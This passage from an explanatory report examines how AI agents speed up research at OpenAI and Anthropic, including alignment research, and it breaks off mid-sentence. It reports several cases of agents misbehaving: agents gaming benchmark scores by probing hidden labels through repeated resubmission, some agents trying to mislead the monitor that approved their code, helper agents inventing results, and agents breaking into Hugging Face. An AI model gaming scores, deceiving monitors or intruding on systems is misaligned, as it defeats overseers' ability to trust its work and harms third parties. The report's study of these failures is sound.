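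### Heavier use and more experiments

Spending on agents at OpenAI has risen much faster than their success rates. The company values each person's daily use at the prices its customers pay:

| Daily use of agents | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

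By October, each researcher's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae (2026). About two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during their busiest periods. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

These figures measure agent use rather than research output, and a researcher can quadruple the bill by having four agents attempt the same task. They do show that OpenAI's staff use agents on a scale most other researchers can't afford. At $2,400 for each of 250 working days, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth of agents a year. An alignment researcher at a university or small non-profit could probably pay for only a fraction of that, so even a large gain at OpenAI might not carry over to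 them.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose during 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

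The count also doesn't show which experiments people ran. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the analysed experiments and training runs used 59% less computing power on models of Astra's class and 17% more on other models, an increase that offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently switched to work that was still allowed. Such a switch would barely change the number of experiments, even if the new ones were less valuable than those they replaced.

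OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. The volume of text is a poor guide to importance, since deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. Still, the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities.

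Agents have also replaced some help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This is fairly good evidence that agents solve everyday technical problems, because it is based on researchers asking colleagues for help less often, not on anyone's rating of the agents' answers. Alignment researchers with similar software problems probably benefit too.

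OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT says the survey had 101 respondents. Someone who would accept a team 40% smaller believes that six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without them. If output were proportional to headcount, agents would multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7 (10 ÷ 6), which is close to what METR's survey respondents reported.

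The real gain is probably smaller than this calculation suggests. A team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output, especially if it can choose who leaves, and over only three months it can rely on earlier work. The trade was also hypothetical. In another internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, but this preference doesn't show how large the gain is.

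### Safety research at OpenAI

The November report's one figure specific to alignment measures human work. Documented human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes the growth to new staff and researchers who moved from other work. The growth picked up after July, when the company was responding to an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

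The increase in safety staff does not show that AI made safety research faster. Agents may have freed some people to move into safety, but a serious incident and a decision to hire would have had the same effect without agents. The increase also makes AI's future contribution harder to measure. If each person wrote papers at the same rate as before, the total number of papers from safety staff would rise by about three quarters without any help from AI.

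Judging by the 77%, OpenAI seems to have still seen a need for many more people in this area, even while it was using agents more than ever. If agents could do most of the safety work, the company might have added agents instead, but so soon after such an incident it may have wanted people to check the work regardless of what agents could do.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from. Infobae reports the answers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report:

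- Researchers working on safety monitoring, and those working on post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), credited people with every idea they named for both models.
- Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had found key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but had only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

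This agrees with the tests of research taste, in which models did worst at choosing between safety projects. Pretraining researchers may also have got more help because their work is easier to score. They can try a suggestion and see whether the model predicts text better, whereas a safety researcher may have no quick way to test whether a new monitoring idea would catch a model that is trying to hide something.

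Credit for an idea is a matter of judgement, though, and people may forget that a model's remark prompted it. The question also covered only the ideas researchers considered central to a released model. Agents could have contributed many smaller ideas, or saved months in testing the human ones, without appearing in the answers. One pretraining researcher still thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

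### Anthropic's code and its pace of progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share does not measure how much faster the work went. A programmer who describes each function in detail and then corrects Claude's version may take as long as before, even though nearly all the code counts as Claude's.

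The amount of code merged is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. In all of his economic models, coding agents alone more than doubled productivity, assuming that each line of code was as valuable and as concisely written as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

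The disagreement matters because the gain in value depends heavily on the quality of the extra code. METR's earlier example of the engineer, in which value was the square root of documents times pull requests, roughly shows the size of the effect. Under that formula, a researcher who produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of everything else produces about 2.8 times as much value. If half of the code is padding, or does things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, the useful amount is only 4 times as large and the researcher produces twice as much value.

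Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the measured tasks fully on its own. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error the models share, such as mistaking a confident report for a finished task, could affect both the work and its grade. The estimate also does not measure speed, since a task can take just as long when Claude leads it.

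Anthropic has measured its pace of progress more directly by combining its models' scores on many tests into a single index and tracking how many points it rises per year. As of September 2026, the company had found no sustained doubling of that pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speed-up was 1.5 or more in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) The figure in the later card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7.

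Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined the question from inside the company, using test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and spending on agents, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 members of staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

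The new estimate does not clearly contradict the September finding, because its interval includes speedup factors well below 2. METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the interval, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. If this means 80% of the extra pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, a progress speed-up of about 1.7 over the earlier period. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in that period, so the speed-up over having no AI could be somewhat larger.

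This is the strongest published evidence that AI speeds up a whole company's progress, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The estimate of AI's share is therefore largely METR's judgement. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

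Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. The polled figure is six times the measured pace, which is a good reason not to use self-reports as estimates of progress.

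The index also leaves out the kind of progress that matters most for alignment. It rises when models solve more well-specified problems, but it would not rise if someone found a method for telling whether a model is hiding its aims. The same tools probably help Anthropic's alignment staff write code and run experiments, but the measurements don't show whether understanding of alignment has also advanced 1.9 times as fast.

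### Warnings to investors

In the October filing for its planned share offering, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Anthropic warns that by using AI to speed up its own research, it may improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures for them. According to Mowshowitz, an amended version filed in November adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes, from reading METR's report and the policy, that the company has already met the definition.

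So the company's September statement that there had been no sustained doubling is no longer its latest position. But a warning to investors is weak evidence about the exact pace, because companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong.

Commercial interests could distort these accounts in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring, and faster progress makes the companies more attractive to investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the offering document as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. But a company that reports very fast progress also invites stricter rules. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration at the time.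 METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access to their data and models.

### Code written and software released

Public records of code avoid some of these problems because anyone can inspect them. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each pull request without AI. It took the middle estimate and assigned the hours to the days the contributor worked on the change.

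| Quarter | Days of work studied | Work worth at least 12 hours | Work worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column probably reflects help from AI. The increase from 2% to 8% over the year starts from only two days out of 101, but the sharp rise since late 2025 is based on many more days. Even in the latest quarter, though, the estimated work came to less than 12 hours on three days out of four, so the days in the last column are not typical.

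The estimates are rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also inferred working days from when contributors saved their changes, so several days of work could look like one if someone saved it all at the end. It regards the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

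In data on 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also studied finished software. According to MIT Sloan's summary, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, developers were doing more than twice as much of it per release as before.

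Some of that extra activity may improve software in ways a count of releases doesn't measure. But writing code is only one step towards a product, and testing, review and decisions about what to build may not have sped up as much. Alignment research could show the same pattern, with many more scripts, training runs and charts for each finding other researchers accept. If so, counts of code or experiments would considerably overstate the field's progress.

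Neither the company records nor Epoch AI's analysis has a comparison group of similar people who did the same kind of work over the same months without AI. A rise in output can also come from new staff, more experience, a project entering a busier phase or improvements in other software. A comparison group may no longer exist at a company where nearly everyone uses agents, and METR's follow-up trial showed how hard it is to persuade people to work without them.

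### Proposals for better records

Companies could still collect more useful data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others, or how often errors by AI escape human review. They propose a set of measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track together, since each has weaknesses of its own. Several would bear directly on alignment:

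- Companies could survey staff about their gains, and test how well AI does research tasks, separately for safety and for capabilities research. This would be fairly easy. Randomised comparisons of people with and without AI could answer the same question better but would take much more effort.
- Records of how researchers divide their time could show whether the hours that agents save go into checking results or into further capabilities work.
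- Reviews of past work could show how many mistakes by AI the human checkers missed. Chan and colleagues expect this to be among the most laborious measures for a company to collect.
- Counts of incidents in which AI systems undermined the research they were doing would show whether faster work also needs closer supervision.

Chan and colleagues suggest that automation may speed up the two fields by different amounts, with safety gaining less because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. Automation may give people more time and better tools for checking the work, but it may also leave them with more results to check and less first-hand knowledge of the code.

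Better surveys would be the easiest improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an Anthropic risk report from February, recommends that the company ask more people, frame its questions differently and offer finer answer options. Such a survey could list alignment staff separately and ask how long their last finished result took, including the checks, and how long it would have taken without AI. The answers would still be estimates, but they would concern completed alignment research instead of code.

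## Trials in which models carry out alignment studies

In 2026 several teams gave agents a whole research problem and let them work on it for days. A person supplied the goal and, in most cases, a way to measure success. The agents did the reading, came up with ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. These trials are relevant to everyday assistance because they show which parts of a study a researcher could hand over. In two trials at Anthropic, agents made large gains on alignment problems that had a clear score. In a third, led by researchers at Princeton, agents worked on open-ended questions and wrote papers that experts on those questions rejected.

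### Supervising a stronger model

People may one day have to oversee AI systems that know more than they do, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by putting a weak model in the person's place. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct labels, though in the worst case it does no better than the weak model.

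Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to agents in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The team measured success by the gap closed, which in this case means:

gap closed = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

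If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel in isolated workspaces. They shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. The team kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. The copies could submit predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned a score. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

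The team let the agents choose the order of their work. In earlier attempts, a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents less successful because it pushed them into full training before they had tried a quick test of the idea. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and made less progress.

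For the human comparison, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

The comparison favours the agents in three ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers worked only about 112 hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test, so the 97% is probably too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a practice set.

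The methods' results on new tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports these results for two of the agents' best methods. The team could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The leading method closed 94% of the gap when models had to check solutions to maths problems, and 47% when they had to check code. The second-best method closed 75% on maths but made the results on code worse.

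The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method failed because they chose a poor way of reading off the model's preferences. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues' fuller account, it had closed 78% of the gap and another method had done better. The study so far offers no evidence that such methods work on large models, though a single failed attempt does not show that they cannot.

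The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and none of the authors had predicted any of them:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and picked that answer.
- On code, agents wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single example, resubmitted everything and watched whether the score rose. This told them the correct label for that example.

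Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Closing one loophole often led the agents to another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach in August to ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. Five are familiar from chatbots: sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and hiding uncertainty. Two involve attacks: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in the data a model processes. The other three are deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

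For each failure, the agents tried to train a small open model to misbehave less:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with instructions for reproducing them.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
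3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's output. Another check made sure that the paper matched the code.
4. The method trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents, who then started the next attempt.

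The score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, where a perfect benchmark result counts as 100%. For three benchmarks with gaps closed c₁, c₂ and c₃, it is:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 80% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. The agents therefore had to look for changes that improved the behaviour in general. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

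Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents closed 82% in one run of more than 150 attempts and averaged 85% over several runs. Sycophancy seems to have been among the hardest, since two runs of the complete system closed only 23% and 29%.

The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team then used an auditing tool called Petri to have another model invent new situations and hold conversations of up to five turns with the trained models. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure. The methods also worked when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are stronger than those from April, probably because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once and never had access to the test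 examples.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper version of the same study, reports that the trained models became worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but its tests were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would probably not accept such a loss in a product. The paper's narrower title and its claim to "largely" preserve ability fit the evidence better than the original wording.

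### Agents and 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The researchers, however, had to submit their ideas without seeing a score. The study's team coded and tested each idea, and the researchers could not revise it afterwards. The agents could see which benchmark had got worse and try again. This matters a great deal when the score is a geometric mean, because an idea that improves two benchmarks but slightly harms the third scores zero, even if a small correction would fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. The agents needed hours to beat the best human ideas, so their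 early attempts also fell short of them.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were all equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the test as a direct comparison.

In its summary, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the human proposals, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on how one reads that figure, the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap without any revision. The central idea in both was to train the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure, and they differed mainly in their details. At least in this case,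 the agents seem to have gained their lead by testing and refining an idea that a person had also had.

The team also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, which suggests that, for problems like these, a researcher would gain little by spending a day writing a starting idea for the agents. This does not show that human ideas are useless to agents, because all the agents had read the human literature, and 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique.

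Nobody measured how long people would need to match the agents' final scores, so the study gives no estimate of time saved. But an agent cost far less, at about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150. A human team that could see its scores would also have needed someone to write and run each attempt, which agents can do cheaply whether the idea comes from a person or an agent.

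### Training a newer model

In a further test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. The agents could create training examples but not change the training method. They had to reduce all ten failures at once, and the team rejected attempts that made any failure significantly worse.

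In about 60 hours, the models tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

These figures probably overstate how close the agents' work comes to Anthropic's full training. The agents worked towards this audit, which covers only the ten failures, while a released model has to behave well in many other situations. The team also did not check whether the improvement would last through further training by reward on other tasks. The test does show that agents can find useful training data for a large, modern model. The April study's one attempt at this, on Sonnet 4, had not succeeded.

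Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 attempts in the main study for cheating and flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some attempts fell into more than one category). None of the 39 became a reported result. The true share could be higher, because Opus 4.8 was used both to run the agents and to check for cheating, and the check depends partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. The team also notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

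### Open-ended questions

Both Anthropic studies specified exactly what the agents should improve, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each agent only the central question from an unpublished paper. They used two such papers, and for each one asked an agent running Opus 4.8 to write its own paper on the question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the original authors, who had spent months thinking about the same problem, could judge its work. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for processors and full web access.

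One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a model's personality can be split into separate traits that can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. This matters for alignment because such traits may affect whether a model exploits flaws in its training or takes actions nobody approved. The other question was how to detect, without the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate after the data have changed.

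The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their reasons concerned the research itself:

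- The personality paper used five traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting typical words, which is close to circular. It also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique.
- The paper on tabular data tried a few warning signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The alternative method it offered was largely a copy of earlier work.

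Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

According to the logs, the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the original researchers' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and never looked for a new one after that, though it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent.

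Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback did not fix the papers. The reviewer that each agent ran itself never recommended acceptance, and its reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the experiments that had caused the objections. The AI reviewers were also too lenient, usually giving a weak rejection where the experts gave a clear one, and they listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones.

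There was little sign of dishonesty. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. In a side result that interested the personality researchers, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, although they would have expected it to from earlier work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the trial on tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent used a real dataset, which was an improvement. However, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the most promising one properly. This trial also produced no new contribution.

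Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to write a paper even when they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, the reviewers raised specific objections, including a circular measurement and a general conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts, which are not matters of taste.

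### What a score provides

Both Chen and colleagues' study and the main trial by Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to do the research, so a difference between models cannot explain the different outcomes. The clearest difference is that in the Anthropic study, a program scored each attempt soon after the agents made it, showing whether it had worked. An agent with poor judgement can still succeed with this feedback, because it can use the score to reject bad ideas. Without a score, it has to recognise for itself that a hypothesis deserves a better test or that a dataset is too small.

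However, the two trials also set different standards of success. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on an untrained model and could do so by refining published methods, while the agents in the other trial had to contribute something new enough for a leading conference. No trial has yet given the same agents the same question with and without a score, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

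A score has to be both fast to obtain and trustworthy to be useful. Five agents working for 48 hours have 240 hours in total, enough for about 150 attempts at 1.6 hours each. If each attempt needed two days of training and testing, the same team would manage five. Loopholes in the April study allowed scores to rise without real progress, and the AI reviews were quick but lenient.

Alignment problems differ greatly in whether they have such a score:

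| Problem | Fast, trustworthy score? |
|---|---|
| Reducing known misbehaviour, such as sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks | Mostly, if there are several benchmarks and a hidden test |
| Weak-to-strong supervision in the laboratory | Yes, because researchers have the correct labels |
| Supervising a model that really knows more than people do | No, because nobody can supply all the correct labels |
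| Finding out what a model knows but does not say | No, because an answer can sound right and still leave something out |
| Preventing failures that are new or very rare | No, because a benchmark needs examples to start from |
| Preventing failures that appear only over days of work by an agent | Possibly trustworthy, but slow |
| Choosing research questions, defining concepts, judging arguments | No, and experts often disagree, as the proposals in TASTE showed |

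The table lists weak-to-strong supervision both with and without a score. Researchers can score the laboratory version only because they know the correct answers, which they hide from the models. People supervising systems beyond their own understanding would not have those answers, so they would have to trust that a method that worked in the laboratory still works.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns about handing AI systems problems whose solutions can't be scored. Even if no system is trying to sabotage the research, its results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe that an unsafe system is safe. The two rejected papers were a mild case, because their flaws were obvious to experts who had spent months on the same questions, and few results will be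 read that carefully.

Researchers may become able to score some of the tasks that now lack a score. The essay *Alignment is not solved* accepts that research taste could delay automation because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably, and suggests training models on examples of good judgement. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will let people train models to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The methods would have to transfer to large models and very different tasks, which they did not do in the trial on Sonnet 4.

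For now, people have to build the scores, and neither Anthropic study quantified the work this takes. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for every benchmark they considered. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into removing shortcuts from their datasets, but the agents still found more. An alignment team using agents this way has to do such work first and inspect the winning methods afterwards.

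Many projects include both problems that have a clear score and problems that need judgement. In the crew experiment, a team could ask agents to find a form of midtraining that keeps the model following the charter even when 2% of the worked examples favour the cheapest crew. The agents could score each variant by the share of choices that follow the charter, and could probably try a hundred variants in a few days. The researchers would have to make the case themselves that success in an invented trading world is evidence about a model with real responsibilities, because no comparable score exists for that.

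## How faster tasks add up to faster research

When AI speeds up only some parts of a researcher's work, the overall gain depends on how much time the other parts take. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of that gain for one researcher. The pace of a whole field also depends on computing power and on how much each additional researcher contributes, and nobody has measured either effect for alignment.

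### The rule for combining speed-ups

Suppose a researcher's work takes T hours without AI, and activity i takes up a share pᵢ of that time. If AI makes the activity sᵢ times as fast, it takes pᵢT/sᵢ hours. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall time speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / Σ (pᵢ / sᵢ)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it gets faster. The table applies it to a hypothetical 40-hour week, with hours rounded.

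| Activity | Share of time | Speed-up | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20% | 1.5 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Writing and discussion | 25% | 1.3 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Thinking | 15% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Coding | 25% | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Waiting for runs | 15% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole week | 100% | 1.41 | 40 | 28.4 |

Coding is three times as fast, but the week overall speeds up by a factor of only 1.41. Even if coding were instant, it would save only another 3.3 hours and raise the factor to 1.60.

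Each further improvement in coding agents would therefore help this researcher less. In mid-2026, a member of the forecasting group that polled AI company researchers in 2024 estimated that AI was speeding up coding at AI companies by a factor of about 2. He expected that factor to be about 20 by the time a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In the example, coding 20 times faster would speed up the researcher's work overall by a factor of 1.57.

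The maximum speed-up rises if AI takes over the other activities too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development. If 1% of the original work still took as long as before, the rule would limit the overall speed-up to 100 times.

The shares in Amdahl's law have to describe how time was spent before AI. In the earlier example, the day was split equally between meetings and coding with AI, and the speed-up was 2.5. If coding had taken half the day before AI, the same fourfold gain would give a speed-up of only 1.6. Using researchers' current time shares in the formula will therefore underestimate the gain.

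### Where the rule misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of whatever has become cheap. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics to allow for this. For a researcher who divides her time between coding and everything else, and does so as productively as possible, the value gain is:

value gain = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

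Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If coding took 25% of the time before AI and is now three times as fast, research becomes 1.20 times as fast when σ is 0, about 1.32 times as fast as σ approaches 1, and 1.50 times as fast when σ is 2.

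Anthropic's records suggest that σ is well above 0 there. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and the proportions were fixed (σ = 0), even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, but Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much. In Kwa's model, this could mean that coding became 23 times as fast and now takes 17% of their time (σ = 0.5), or that it became 4.8 times as fast and takes 83% (σ = 2). The value gain is similar in both cases (2.75 and 2.91) and exceeds the Amdahl ceiling of 2.

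However, the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI helps least with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also choose tasks because AI makes them easy or fun.

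Quick experiments can also replace careful thought, which the example treats as fixed. A researcher who can test twenty versions of a method overnight has less need to work out in advance which one is best. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much time this could save. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours. Two of the most active contributors said that most of the time went into ideas that did not work. Trying many ideas works well in this contest because training time is a reliable measure of success. In alignment, it works only for problems with a similarly reliable measure.

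Agents can also work in parallel, so the researcher's time and the time until a result arrives may shrink by different amounts. Suppose a task would take her three hours, and an agent finishes it in two, including the 20 minutes she spends instructing it and checking the result. The result arrives 1.5 times as fast but takes a ninth as much of her time. She can run several agents at once if their tasks are independent. If each task depends on the result of the last, the series finishes only 1.5 times as fast.

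More agents do not add up like more people, either. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. If λ is the share of possible improvements that the agent can find, the share still left after people and agents have searched is:

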